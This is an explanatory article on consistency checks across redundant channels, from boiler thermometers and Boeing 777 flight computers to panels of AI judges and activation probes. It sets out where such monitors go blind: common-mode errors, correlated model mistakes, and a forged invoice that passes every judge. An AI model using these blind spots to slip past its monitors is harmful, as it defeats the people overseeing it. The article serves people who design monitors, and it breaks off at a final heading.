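# Consistency checks between independent channels as AI safety monitors, and the failures they cannot see

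## What is a consistency check between channels?

A consistency check is a monitor that compares two or more routes to the same answer and raises an alarm when they disagree. It has no access to the true answer. Engineers have used such checks in aircraft flight controls and nuclear power plants for decades. Developers of AI systems now apply the idea to large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge quantities of text to produce text. They ask one model the same question several times, or ask several models, and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the answers may all be wrong in the same way.

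A boiler has three thermometers. The water is at 180 °C, and the thermometers read 180.2, 179.7 and 180.1. Each thermometer, with its wiring and electronics, is a *channel*, meaning one route from an input to an answer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *On-line Monitoring for Improving Performance of Nuclear Power Plants Part 1* (2008) counts all of this equipment as the channel, because an amplifier can drift as well as a sensor. A *voter* turns the three readings into one value, here by taking the middle one, 180.1. A *residual* measures how far the channels depart from the relation they should satisfy. Here, all three readings should be equal, and each channel's residual is its reading minus the voter's value. The check raises an alarm when the size of a residual exceeds the *threshold*, say 2 degrees.

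Now suppose one thermometer breaks and reads 164. The middle reading becomes 179.7, so the voter's value hardly changes, but the broken channel's residual rises to 15.7 degrees and sets off the alarm. The check can also make mistakes. If cold feedwater flows past one thermometer and cools it by 4 degrees, the alarm sounds though nothing has broken, which is a *false alarm*. If a faulty thermometer is off by only 1.5 degrees, the residual stays under the threshold and no alarm sounds, which is a *miss*. A tighter threshold would catch that fault but cause more false alarms.

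No threshold can detect an error common to all three thermometers. Suppose a technician has calibrated them against a reference instrument that reads 10 degrees low. The water is really at 190 °C, but the dials show 180.2, 179.7 and 180.1, the same figures as on the good day. Write each reading as *T* + *b* + *e*, where *T* is the true temperature, *b* is the error common to all three thermometers and *e* is the thermometer's own error. The middle reading is then *T* + *b* plus the middle value of *e*. Subtracting it from any reading cancels both *T* and *b*. The residuals therefore depend only on the thermometers' own errors, and the shared error could be 10 degrees or 100 without changing them.

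This is a *common-mode failure*, in which several channels fail together in the same way and so still agree. The faulty reference is the *shared cause*. Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, describe common-mode failures as the main threat to safety-critical systems, ahead of the physical breakdowns that redundancy handles well. The sources they list include lightning, heat, and mistakes in the requirements that every copy of a design shares.

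Nuclear regulators have faced the boiler problem in practice. The company Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS) proposed that power plants stop recalibrating every pressure transmitter on a fixed schedule and instead compare each one with the average of its group, recalibrating those that deviated. The *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* records the concern of the commission's (NRC) staff that a single effect could shift a whole group together, which the comparison would not detect. The NRC's *Issue 3* had pointed out that redundant instruments are often identical, sense the same variable and work under the same conditions, so their drift is not independent. The NRC asked AMS what justified running such a group without periodically calibrating at least one transmitter against a known standard. In its *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021),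 AMS added a procedure for setting "backstops", limits on how long a group may run before someone calibrates one of its members.

Calibrating one instrument is enough to make the comparison work again. If a technician resets one of the boiler's thermometers against an accurate reference, it reads 190 while the other two still read 180, and the alarm sounds. The voter then marks the accurate thermometer as faulty because the other two agree. Correcting that mistake requires knowing, as the technician does, which thermometer was calibrated against an outside reference.

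### Why compare at all?

Comparing channels is attractive when the true value is hard to obtain or unavailable. In a power plant it is hard to obtain, because conventional calibration means isolating an instrument and feeding it a series of known inputs. Operators can instead compare redundant channels while the plant runs, and in most plants they do so once every shift, according to the IAEA. For temperature sensors, *Aging of nuclear plant resistance temperature detectors* describes cross-calibration, a comparison of the installed sensors with one another, as normal practice at least once per fuel cycle.

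Nobody can check the answers to some of the questions people ask AI systems. When a chess engine that plays better than any human evaluates a position, no human can say whether the evaluation is right, and a forecast can't be compared with the true answer until the event. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing a model's answers against each other. If some inputs stand in a relation *P*, and *P* implies that the true answers must stand in a relation *Q*, then a model whose answers break *Q* has made at least one mistake. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model answers 40%, anyone can tell that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong without knowing how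 good Argentina is.

A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. A model can also pass the check with poor forecasts, so passing proves very little. For example, a model that gave Argentina a 1% chance of winning and a 2% chance of surviving the group stage would satisfy the rule, though both forecasts are poor.

The thermometers fit the same scheme, with equality as the relation. Hitt and Mulcare note that even simple voting depends on a known relationship between measurements, namely that the sensors measure precisely the same variable. Engineers can also use more complex relationships, such as the one between the flow out of a tank and the fall in its level. Comparing a measurement with a value computed from different measurements is called *analytical redundancy*. Its equations are often parity relations, which equal zero when everything is working correctly.

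### The central assumption

Consistency checks assume that channels fail in different ways. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies this assumption to a laboratory where a researcher and an AI assistant both look for hazards. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards, the assistant misses 30%, and the two sets of misses are unrelated, then both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. But if the assistant misses everything the researcher misses and more, the joint misses stay at 20% and the assistant adds nothing. Radpour expects human and AI errors to be largely unrelated, because a model does not tire or lose focus late in a shift. This expectation is based on reasoning about how people and models fail, and it needs to be tested by measurement in each setting. Radpour also notes that the assumption fails when people defer uncritically to a wrong AI output, in which case the laboratory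 has only one channel where it appears to have two.

"Differently" can mean that channels fail on different occasions, or that they fail on the same occasion with different wrong answers. Thermometers can do either. If two of them break at once, and one reads 164 while the other reads 210, the alarm still sounds. Many AI monitors can differ only in when they fail, because their only possible answers are approve and block. The only wrong answer for a fraudulent payment is to approve it, so any two monitors that are both wrong about it agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty for LLM judges, which are models that grade or supervise the output of other models. When two judges agree, their agreement does not show whether both are correct or both have made the same error.

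### Masking, detecting and identifying

Designers use redundant channels to mask, detect and identify failures. Masking means delivering a good value even though a channel has failed, detecting means establishing that something has failed, and identifying, which control engineers call fault isolation, means finding the channel responsible. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) defines detection as a yes-or-no decision on whether any fault is present, and treats isolation as significantly harder because it needs such a decision for each component.

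Comparing two channels can reveal a fault but not which channel has it. If one thermometer reads 180 and the other 164, at least one is wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. Hitt and Mulcare describe how an aircraft system can handle a disagreement when only two channels remain. It uses the lower of the two signals, so that a runaway channel cannot drive a control surface to its limit, and stops performing the function if the disagreement persists.

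With a third channel, a system can outvote a faulty one, which masks the fault and identifies its source. *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) states that this works only if no more than one component can fail at a time. If two of the boiler's three thermometers drift to 164 together, the voter outputs 164 and the working thermometer has the largest residual. The alarm correctly signals a failure, but the output is wrong and the working thermometer is identified as the faulty one. A system that automatically replaces the outvoted channel would then remove the last good one. Some methods identify the faulty channel only when a single channel fails. The technique in *Real-Time Kinematics-Based Sensor-Fault Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), for example, reports only that at least one sensor has failed when two or more fail at once.

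Because a voter keeps delivering good values after one channel fails, it can mask a permanent fault. The system then has one fewer working channel than its designers intended when the next failure occurs. Aircraft systems therefore combine a voter with comparators that identify the bad channel and disconnect it.

The voter's rule also determines how often the system stops. Hitt and Mulcare define reliability as the probability that the output is correct and the voter has not declared it unsafe. Safety is that probability plus the probability that the voter does declare it unsafe. The remaining probability is that of a miss, a wrong output with no warning. A voter that requires unanimity makes misses less likely, but it also halts the system whenever a single channel fails. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, applies this rule to AI.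 It runs identical AI components side by side, accepts a result only when they all agree, and has a person review the rest. CSIRO presents the pattern as a protection against both malicious hardware and unreliable AI components, but the case for it is much stronger on hardware. Consensus can expose one failed chip, while identical components given the same input repeat any mistake they all learned in training.

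### What counts as a channel in an AI system

Channels in an AI system can share a machine, or even a model. The table lists the main arrangements. "Weights" are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds.

| Channels compared | What raises the alarm | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one model | The answers vary from run to run | The same weights and the same prompt produce every sample. |
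| Reworded questions | The answer changes with the wording | One model answers them all, and every wording may carry the same false premise. |
| Logically related questions | The answers break a rule of logic or arithmetic | One model answers them all, and a false picture of the world can be coherent. |
| Different models | The models give different answers | Their training texts overlap, and they usually receive the same question and documents. |
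| One model given different evidence | The verdict depends on the record it reads | The same weights interpret every record. |
| Stated reasoning against internal activity or actions | The explanation does not fit the activity or the deed | The same training shaped both, and both respond to the same input. |
| A rule-based program beside a model | The program and the model reach different verdicts | Both depend on the same policy, and often on the same records. |

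A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so sampling it repeatedly can produce different answers to the same question. A majority vote over the samples reduces the random part of the error, but it doesn't reduce *self-consistent errors*, which are wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that even AI validators with different prompts or roles may still share their model family's biases, weaknesses in following instructions, and exposure to test questions during training. Using models from different companies removes some of these shared causes, but researchers have measured substantial correlation between the errors of different models too.

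Changing the evidence addresses another shared cause of failure. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) considers an AI agent that proposes to pay a supplier's invoice. Three judges read the invoice e-mail, in which a fraudster has replaced the supplier's bank account with another. The forgery reaches all three, however good they are, so Zanolini calls them "one monitor counted three times". Each judge could instead have its own *evidence source*, an independent record against which it checks the proposed action. If one judge reads the invoice e-mail, another the company's own vendor record, and a third the supplier's portal, the forgery reaches only the first. This protects against a forged document even if all three judges run on the same model, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in how that model reads documents in general.

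Comparing stated reasoning with internal activity is a check within a single model. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true, then compare that estimate with what the model writes. A mismatch may show that the text misreports what the model computed. But if training has left the model with a false belief, the probe and the text can agree on it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* points out that two models can reach identical outputs through different internal processes, so internal activity may also provide information about agreement between models.

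A rule-based program differs most from the others. In Zanolini's payment example, it compares fields, such as the account number on the invoice and the one in the vendor record, so a persuasive note cannot change the result. But it still checks only whether the action matches the request and the evidence, so a payment that an intruder requests through a hacked account passes both the program and the judges if every field is in order.

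## How do aircraft and process plants compare redundant channels?

Aircraft carry several copies of their most important sensors. The flight computer has to reduce the copies' readings to one number and stop using any copy that has failed. A process plant's safety system has a simpler job, because it only determines whether to shut the plant down. Both industries can also check a sensor against other kinds of instruments, using a physical law that relates their measurements.

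### Voting among like sensors

A voter that takes the middle of three readings, as the boiler's does, tolerates any single broken sensor, because the middle value always lies between the two good readings or equals one of them. Averaging makes better use of the sensors while they all work, because their random errors partly cancel, but a broken sensor can shift the result. When one of the boiler's thermometers fails and reads 164 while the others read 179.7 and 180.1, the middle value is 179.7 and the average is 174.6.

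Aircraft voters often combine the two methods. *Soft Computing Applications in Aircraft Sensor Management and Flight Control Law Reconfiguration* (Oosterom, Babuška and Verbruggen, 2002) describes the conventional arrangement for three sensors. The voter takes the middle reading as a reference, limits how far the other two can differ from it, and averages all three. With a limit of 1 degree, the boiler's broken thermometer would count as 178.7, and the average would be 179.5.

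A separate monitor decides when to drop a sensor. It adds two to a counter each time the sensor differs from the voted value by more than a threshold, and subtracts one each time it does not. When the counter reaches a set value, the monitor permanently disconnects the sensor. A brief glitch therefore has no lasting effect, but a sensor that exceeds the threshold more than about a third of the time will eventually be disconnected.

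Oosterom and colleagues show a drawback of this arrangement in simulations of a small business jet. A drifting sensor pulls the voted value away from the truth until the limit takes effect. When the monitor then disconnects the sensor, the voted value jumps, which moves the elevator and therefore the aircraft. Their alternative gradually reduces the weight of a sensor that differs from the others, so that its weight is zero by the time the monitor removes it. This makes the transition smoother but still assumes that the majority is right.

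When only two sensors remain, there is no majority, so the conventional voter averages their readings and discards both if they differ too much. An aircraft that must keep a signal after two successive failures therefore needs four sensors. Oosterom and colleagues give pitch rate, the speed at which the nose rises or falls, as an example of a signal that an aircraft must not lose.

The rules are short but hard to get working in a large system. Space Shuttle engineers first planned to compare redundant data, discard outliers and select the middle value. According to NASA, this process had looked relatively simple but "proved to be extremely complex and troublesome".

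### Votes to shut down a plant

A plant's emergency system monitors for a dangerous condition, such as excessive pressure in a vessel, and shuts the plant down when it occurs, which engineers call a trip. A missed trip can destroy the vessel, while a spurious trip stops production and puts the equipment through an unnecessary shutdown. A voting rule that requires more channels to agree before a trip makes spurious trips less likely but missed trips more likely.

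Suppose each pressure switch is stuck in the no-shutdown position 1% of the time and in the shutdown position another 1%, and that the switches fail independently. The common arrangements then perform as follows.

| Arrangement | Shuts down when | Chance of missing a real demand | Chance of a spurious demand at a given moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single switch | The switch calls for it | 1% | 1% |
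| One-out-of-two | Either switch calls for it | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two-out-of-two | Both switches call for it | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two-out-of-three | Any two switches call for it | 0.03% | 0.03% |

One-out-of-two misses a real demand only if both switches fail to respond, which has a 0.01 × 0.01 chance, or 0.01%. But either switch can stop the plant by itself, so the chance of a false trip is about 2%. Two-out-of-two reverses these figures. Two-out-of-three fails in either direction only when two switches are wrong in the same way. Three pairs could do this, so the chance of each kind of failure is about 0.03%. Adding a third switch therefore avoids the 2% failure chance of both two-switch arrangements, though dirt in a shared pipe could still disable all three switches at once.

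The third switch also makes testing easier, because a technician can take one switch out of service while the other two still protect the running plant. Those two work as one-out-of-two if the system counts the missing switch as a signal to shut down, and as two-out-of-two if it doesn't.

Designers face the same choice with a panel of AI judges that can only approve or block an action. If a single objection blocks a payment, the panel will stop more fraud but also more legitimate payments.

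### The Boeing 777's flight computers

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's control movements into electrical commands to the actuators that move the rudder, elevators and other surfaces. The industry usually requires such electronics to have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues in *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*. Boeing met this requirement on the 777 by triplicating nearly everything. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) lists three of each hardware resource: computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths.

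The three primary flight computers each contain three processing units, called lanes, for nine in all. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a chapter by a Boeing engineer, explains how their outputs become one command. Four electronic units, which also control the actuators, read the position of the pilot's controls and send it to the computers over three data buses. Every lane then calculates the same control laws, the formulas that turn the pilot's input into positions for the control surfaces. In each computer, one master lane transmits the result. The computer compares the three lanes' outputs, and two lanes that agree can mark the third as failed.

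The computers next compare their commands. Each computer takes the middle of the three commands for an actuator, even if another computer produced it, and sends it on, so all three send the same number. Without this step their commands would differ slightly, because the computers are not synchronized, and several actuators move one surface. Jackson (1996), in *Method and apparatus for implementing a databus voter*, a Boeing patent, describes this voting as a way to stop the actuators from pushing against each other, which engineers call a force fight.

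The computers compare redundant sensors in a similar way. If one of the three radio altimeters shows 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200, the computers use the middle reading, so the error has no effect. If another altimeter then fails and the remaining two disagree by more than a preset amount, the computers reject both, and the functions that depend on radio altitude lose that input.

Because of this redundancy, some repairs can wait. An airline may fly a 777 for ten days with two of the nine lanes out of service, if the two lanes are in different computers, or for one day with a whole computer out. The 777 also has a direct mode, in which the actuator electronics do not act on commands from the flight computers.

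Bartley calls the nine lanes identical, while Wheeler and colleagues describe three dissimilar processors in each computer, running software that Boeing compiled with different compilers. Both descriptions can be true if "identical" refers to the lanes' function. Different processors and compilers protect against a flaw in one chip or one compiler, but not against a mistake in the control laws. Every lane computes those laws, so all nine would agree on the wrong command.

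### Checking a reading against other kinds of instrument

Duplicate sensors are expensive and add weight and wiring. *Fault Tolerant Digital Flight Control with Analytical Redundancy* (Cunningham, Carlson and Hendrick, 1977) complains that voting wastes as much as a full channel of sensor hardware, and that sensors spread through an airframe also act as antennas for lightning. *Control System Failure Monitoring Using Generalized Parity Relations* (Van Schalkwyk, 1991) points out that tripling every component is impractical for a large space structure with around 200 control components. Analytical redundancy can check a sensor without adding another copy.

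The mathematics is short. Put the readings in a list *y* and the true quantities behind them in a list *x*. If the sensors respond linearly, then

*y* = *Hx* + *n*

where *n* is noise and *H* is a matrix, a table of known numbers that gives what each sensor should read for any true state. A *parity vector* *w* is a list of weights, one for each reading, which the designer chooses so that *wH* = 0. The residual is the weighted sum of the readings:

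*r* = *wy* = *wHx* + *wn* = *wn*

The true state has dropped out. Whatever the system is doing, *r* contains only noise until a sensor fails.

Suppose a water pipe splits into two branches, with a flow meter on the main pipe and one on each branch. The true state *x* consists of the two branch flows. The main meter should read their sum, so the rows of *H* are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weights (1, −1, −1) satisfy *wH* = 0, and the residual is the main flow minus the two branch flows. With 30 and 20 litres a second in the branches, the residual is 50 − 30 − 20 = 0. If both flows double, it is still 100 − 60 − 40 = 0. But if the first branch's meter sticks at 30 while the flows double, the residual becomes 100 − 30 − 40 = 30. No two of these meters measure the same flow, so a simple vote among them would be meaningless.

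The number of independent relations is normally the number of readings minus the number of unknown quantities. Three thermometers measuring one temperature give two relations, which is enough to identify a single bad thermometer. Three flow meters measuring two unknown flows give one relation, which is enough to detect that a meter has failed but not to identify which one.

The same algebra shows exactly which errors are invisible. If faults add a list of errors *f* to the readings, the residual changes by *wf*. This change is zero for every parity vector *w* whenever *f* = *Hc* for some *c*, which means the readings match what healthy sensors would give if the true state were *x* + *c*. The thermometer errors are invisible when all three are wrong by the same amount. The flow meter errors are invisible when they balance, as when the main meter and one branch meter both read 10 too high.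 An intruder who can alter several readings can create such a pattern on purpose.

### Imperfect models and relations over time

In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (1984), Chow and Willsky divided fault detection into two stages, generating residuals and deciding what they mean. They described the available relations as a *parity space*, the set of all suitable vectors *w*, and argued that robustness should come from the choice of residuals. They treated design as a minimax problem, in which the designer picks the residual with the best worst-case performance.

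Robustness matters because nobody knows *H* exactly. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1985), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, use an example in which one sensor should read *a* times another, so the residual is *y*₂ − *ay*₁. Suppose the designer believes *a* is 2 but it is really 2.1. A healthy pair then gives a residual of 10 when the first sensor reads 100 and 20 when it reads 200, which the designer could easily mistake for a fault that grows with the signal. Lou and colleagues find the weights that keep healthy residuals smallest on average across all plausible values of *a*. For larger systems, their method also ranks the relations by reliability, so a designer can use only the good ones.

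Some relations hold only over time. Van Schalkwyk gives the case of a vehicle whose commanded force is known. Newton's law predicts the change in speed, and the residual is the measured change minus the prediction. If a 1,000-kilogram vehicle receives a command for 500 newtons, its speed should rise by 1 metre per second in two seconds. A faulty speedometer that shows a rise of only 0.6 gives a residual of −0.4. An engine that delivers 300 newtons instead of 500 gives the same residual, because the speed actually rises by only 0.6, so one relation alone cannot distinguish the two faults.

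With several sensors, a designer can build a separate relation for each one from the commands and that sensor's own past readings. A failed sensor then disturbs only its own residual, while a failed motor usually disturbs all the residuals. Van Schalkwyk applied such relations to recordings from the Mini-Mast, an experimental space structure at NASA's Langley centre, with simulated failures added.

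An *observer* is a program that performs the comparison continuously. It keeps an estimate of the system's state, uses a model to predict each sensor's next reading, and takes the difference between prediction and reading as the residual. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading and repeats. A Kalman filter is an observer that sets the size of this correction according to how noisy the sensors and the model are. When a sensor drifts slowly, the correction can make the estimate drift with it, which keeps the residual small and can hide the fault.

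Cunningham and colleagues simulated Kalman filters and simpler observers for the A-7D attack aircraft and found that the two methods detected faults about equally well. Identifying the faulty sensor was much harder if the aircraft had only one sensor of each kind, at least with a reasonable amount of computing for 1977. They recommended keeping two of each sensor, comparing the pair to detect a fault, and using the filters to work out which one had failed.

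### Finding the bad sensor of a pair

NASA flew a system of this type on its F-8 Digital Fly-by-Wire research aircraft between 1979 and 1981. *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis* (Deckert, 1983) describes the program, which the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory designed to identify the first failure in a pair of sensors, a task that would take three sensors with voting. The program ran alongside the aircraft's normal system and did not affect control of the aircraft.

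Suppose one pitch-rate gyro reads 3 degrees per second and its twin reads zero. The difference reveals a fault, and the program finds the faulty gyro by comparing each one with the attitude platform, a separate instrument that measures the aircraft's angles. If the pitch angle has not changed after a second, the gyro reading 3 has accumulated an error of 3 degrees, and its twin has accumulated none. The model relating pitch rate to pitch angle has to be accurate only for the short time between detecting the disagreement and settling it, which makes it much easier to build.

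To decide whether a gyro has failed, the program uses a *sequential probability ratio test*. For every sample, it calculates how much more likely the residual would be if the gyro had an error of a specified size than if the gyro were healthy. It combines these ratios across samples and declares the gyro failed when the combined ratio reaches about 10,000 to 1. The engineers modified the test so that, before counting a residual as evidence, the program allows for the largest error that a healthy sensor and an imperfect model could plausibly produce. The program also requires evidence against the gyro itself, so it never declares a gyro failed merely because its twin looks healthy.

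In steady flight, the program took 0.9 seconds on average to identify a pitch gyro with a simulated error of about 3 degrees per second. It took more than 7 seconds for an accelerometer along the aircraft's length, because that test compares acceleration with changes in airspeed, which wind can also cause. The engineers had made a generous allowance for wind, which slowed the decision. When a real electrical fault developed in one of the two vanes that measure the angle of the oncoming air, an early version of the program identified the bad vane 24 seconds before the normal system detected any problem.

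These results are good, but they come from only about nine hours of flight, which Deckert acknowledges is too short to measure the rates of false alarms and misses. The engineers also had to study flight recordings at length to learn the sensors' quirks, which would be impractical for every aircraft in a fleet. Deckert concludes that the statistical rule mattered less than deciding whether a slowly changing residual came from a failed sensor or from an ordinary error in the model.

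During hard turns, the program on the F-8 had difficulty identifying some simulated faults in the accelerometers that measure vertical load. After a long analysis, the engineers traced the difficulty to an error shared by the two Mach meters, which measure speed relative to the speed of sound. Both appeared to read 0.05 too low, and both took their pressure from the same openings in the aircraft's skin. The designers had set 0.05 as the error that defined a failed Mach meter, but comparing the two meters could not reveal the error because they agreed. It showed up only in a relation that combined speed with other measurements. When the engineers corrected the recorded data for this error and reran the program, the accelerometer tests worked very well.

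In Deckert's case, using a physical relation to check unlike instruments against each other revealed an error that comparing two matching sensors had not. But the error looked like a problem with the accelerometers, and people had to work out where it came from.

### Climb rate, airspeed and the static port

An airliner's climb rate, airspeed and flight path angle obey a simple relation in still air:

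climb rate = airspeed × sin(flight path angle)

At 100 metres per second and an angle of 3 degrees, the aircraft should climb at 100 × 0.0523, or 5.2 metres per second. The computer can also calculate the climb rate independently from how quickly the altimeter reading changes. If the airspeed indicator wrongly reads 80, the relation predicts 4.2 metres per second, but the altimeter still gives 5.2, so the residual is about 1 metre per second.

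The check is weak at small angles. A 20% error in airspeed produced a difference of only 1 metre per second, which a gust could also produce. In level flight the sine is zero, so the predicted climb rate is zero whatever the airspeed indicator reads, and the check cannot detect an airspeed error.

Wheeler and colleagues analysed a version of this relation that adds up the predicted climb and compares the result with the altimeter. Small errors accumulate in the sum, so the design includes a filter that gives old differences less and less weight. The filter can also hide a small constant fault. They compared this system with two altitude sensors of the same type, for an aircraft flying at 45 metres per second and climbing at half a degree. At any moment after a fault, the probability of detecting it was 99.95% with the two altitude sensors and 99.77% with the mixed instruments. The probability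 of a false alarm was 2.7% with the two altitude sensors and 2.0% with the mixed instruments. The two systems performed similarly, but the figures depend on parameters chosen for illustration and assume that the sensors fail independently.

The mixed instruments are not fully independent. An altimeter measures static pressure, the pressure of the undisturbed air, through a small opening called a static port. An airspeed indicator subtracts static pressure from the total pressure in a forward-facing tube. Both instruments can use the same port, and in Wheeler and colleagues' equations a single static-pressure fault affects both altitude and airspeed.

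The check then detects some faults more easily than others. Suppose that dirt or damage makes the port's pressure a constant 335 pascals too high, the size of fault in their example. Near sea level at 100 metres per second, the altimeter reads about 28 metres too low and the airspeed indicator about 2.7 metres per second too slow. The altitude reading still changes at the correct rate, so in a 3-degree climb the residual is only 2.7 × 0.0523, or 0.14 metres per second, which is easy to miss in the noise. But if the port is completely blocked, the altimeter reading stops changing during the climb and the residual rises to around 5 metres per second. Two altimeters on the blocked port would both stop, so comparing them would show no disagreement.

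### A mass balance in a plant

A storage tank has a meter on its inlet, a meter on its outlet and a gauge that measures the level. Water does not appear or vanish, so the flow in, minus the flow out, must equal the rate at which the mass in the tank increases. The residual is

*r* = inflow − outflow − rate of increase

Suppose 50 kilograms enter a tank each second and 30 leave. The tank should gain 20 kilograms a second, and if its floor area is 4 square metres, the level should rise by 5 millimetres a second. An operator then opens the outlet valve further, so that 40 kilograms a second leave, but the outlet meter sticks at 30. The level now rises half as fast, which corresponds to a gain of 10 kilograms a second, so the residual is 50 − 30 − 10 = 10 kilograms a second. A leak of 10 kilograms a second would produce the same residual even if the meter worked. Either fault needs attention,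 but the operator must inspect the equipment to find out which has occurred.

Suppose a technician calibrated both flow meters on the same faulty test rig, so that each reads 10% too high. While the true flows are both 50, both meters read 55, the tank level stays constant and the residual is zero. If the outflow falls to 30, the meters read 55 and 33 while the tank gains 20, which leaves a residual of 2. Operators may therefore learn more about their meters while filling the tank than during weeks of steady running.

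Operators can use a different physical law to detect the error without waiting for the flow to change. If a heater warms the incoming water by 10 degrees, a flow of 50 kilograms a second requires about 2,090 kilowatts and a flow of 55 requires about 2,300. The heater's electricity meter shows the lower figure, assuming that little heat escapes. The test rig affected the flow meters but not the electricity meter or the thermometers, so this check does not share the flow meters' error.

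### Physical laws and mere agreement

Conservation of mass holds whether or not the meters work, so engineers can write down the balance before they install any sensors. A shared error goes undetected only if it changes the readings in proportions that still satisfy the balance. The error in the two flow meters did so only while the flows were equal, whereas the boiler's miscalibrated thermometers passed their own check at every temperature.

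Asking several language models the same question is like reading the three thermometers, since the only relation to check is that the answers should match. No conservation law links a model's opinion about a supplier's honesty to any other measurable quantity. Some tasks do provide a relation from outside the models. For example, the items on an invoice must add up to the total, and an AI-written program must produce the right output on cases whose answers people already know. But these relations cover only part of the task. A forged invoice can still add up, because arithmetic constrains the amounts and not the bank account.

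## Where should the alarm threshold sit?

A threshold close to zero catches small faults but turns ordinary noise into alarms. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, each with independent Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their readings then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, so a threshold of three standard deviations would be about 4.24. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* reports that the Shuttle's designers used the same rule, allowing two compared readings to differ by up to √2 × 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one reading.

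Two healthy sensors differ by more than 4.24 on 0.27% of samples, which at ten samples a second means about 97 false alarms an hour. The threshold also misses real faults. If one sensor develops a constant error of 5, the difference averages 5, but noise brings it under 4.24 on about 30% of samples.

If both sensors develop the error of 5, the errors cancel, as they did with the boiler's thermometers, and the alarm rate returns to 0.27%, the rate for a healthy pair.

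### Waiting for more evidence

One way to reduce false alarms is to require several exceedances in a row. If the samples are independent, the chance that three in a row exceed 4.24 by accident is 0.0027³, and false alarms fall from 97 an hour to about 0.0007, or one in 1,400 hours. However, the alarm also responds more slowly to real errors, taking 0.6 seconds on average instead of 0.1 for an error of 5 in one sensor.

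The delay is much longer for small errors, because they seldom push three successive samples over the threshold. A *cumulative sum* detects them sooner by adding up weak evidence from many samples. To detect an error of 2, the program subtracts 1 from each residual and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. While both sensors are working properly, each sample lowers the total by 1 on average, so it stays near zero. After the error appears, each sample raises the total by 1 on average, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a set level. The program uses a second total to detect negative errors in the same way.

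The table gives the average time to an alarm after one sensor develops a constant error. The alarm threshold for the cumulative sum is 16.8, which gives it the same false-alarm rate as alarming after three exceedances in a row.

| Rule | False alarms per hour | Error of 5 | Error of 3 | Error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample beyond 4.24 | 97 | 0.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| One sample beyond 7.94 | 0.0007 | 5 seconds | 7 minutes | 2 hours |
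| Three in a row beyond 4.24 | 0.0007 | 0.6 seconds | 18 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Cumulative sum | 0.0007 | 0.5 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

The single-sample rule with a threshold of 4.24 is fast, but it gives a false alarm every 37 seconds, so an operator would soon ignore it. Raising the threshold to 7.94 fixes the false alarm problem but makes the rule nearly useless for detecting small errors.

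Oosterom and colleagues describe a counter that adds two for each sample over the threshold and subtracts one otherwise, so it can keep rising despite an occasional sample under the threshold. In this example, with an error of 5, 70% of samples exceed the threshold of 4.24, and the count rises by about 1.1 per sample on average. With an error of 3, only 19% of samples exceed it, and the count keeps falling back towards zero.

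All these figures assume that noise is independent from one sample to the next. If a disturbance lasts a full second, ten successive samples carry the same noise. Three exceedances in a row are then no stronger evidence than one, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.0007 to about ten an hour. Timing rules can also let bad data through. In 2008, brief spikes in sensor data got past the filter in a Qantas A330's flight computers.

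The sequential probability ratio test on NASA's F-8 research aircraft uses nearly the same sum as the cumulative method. Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978), in *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification*, set out the calculation. If *f* is the error the test looks for, *r* the residual and *v* the variance of its noise, each sample changes the logarithm of the odds in favour of a fault by

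(*f* / *v*) × (*r* − *f*/2)

In the example, *f* is 2 and *v* is 2, so the change is *r* − 1, the same amount the cumulative sum adds. In the F-8 test, the program declares a fault if the total reaches an upper limit and declares the sensor healthy if it reaches a lower one. Between the two limits, it takes another sample. For given error rates, this procedure needs the fewest samples on average.

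The formula also limits how small an error the test can safely look for. Any steady residual larger than *f*/2 pushes the total towards a fault, even if it comes from a harmless offset in a healthy instrument. The designer must therefore set *f* to more than twice the largest offset a healthy instrument may have. Deckert and colleagues followed this rule when they defined success for the comparison of like sensors, which averages their difference over a moving window. They counted an alarm as false only if the error was less than half the size that defines a failure, and they counted silence as a miss only if the error exceeded that size. They accepted either response for errors between those two sizes.

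Their design normally starts the sequential tests, which compare a sensor with other types of instrument, when two sensors of the same type disagree. It also starts them at regular intervals while the sensors agree, to find changes that affect both, such as heat on two instruments mounted in the same part of the aircraft.

### Noise that changes with conditions

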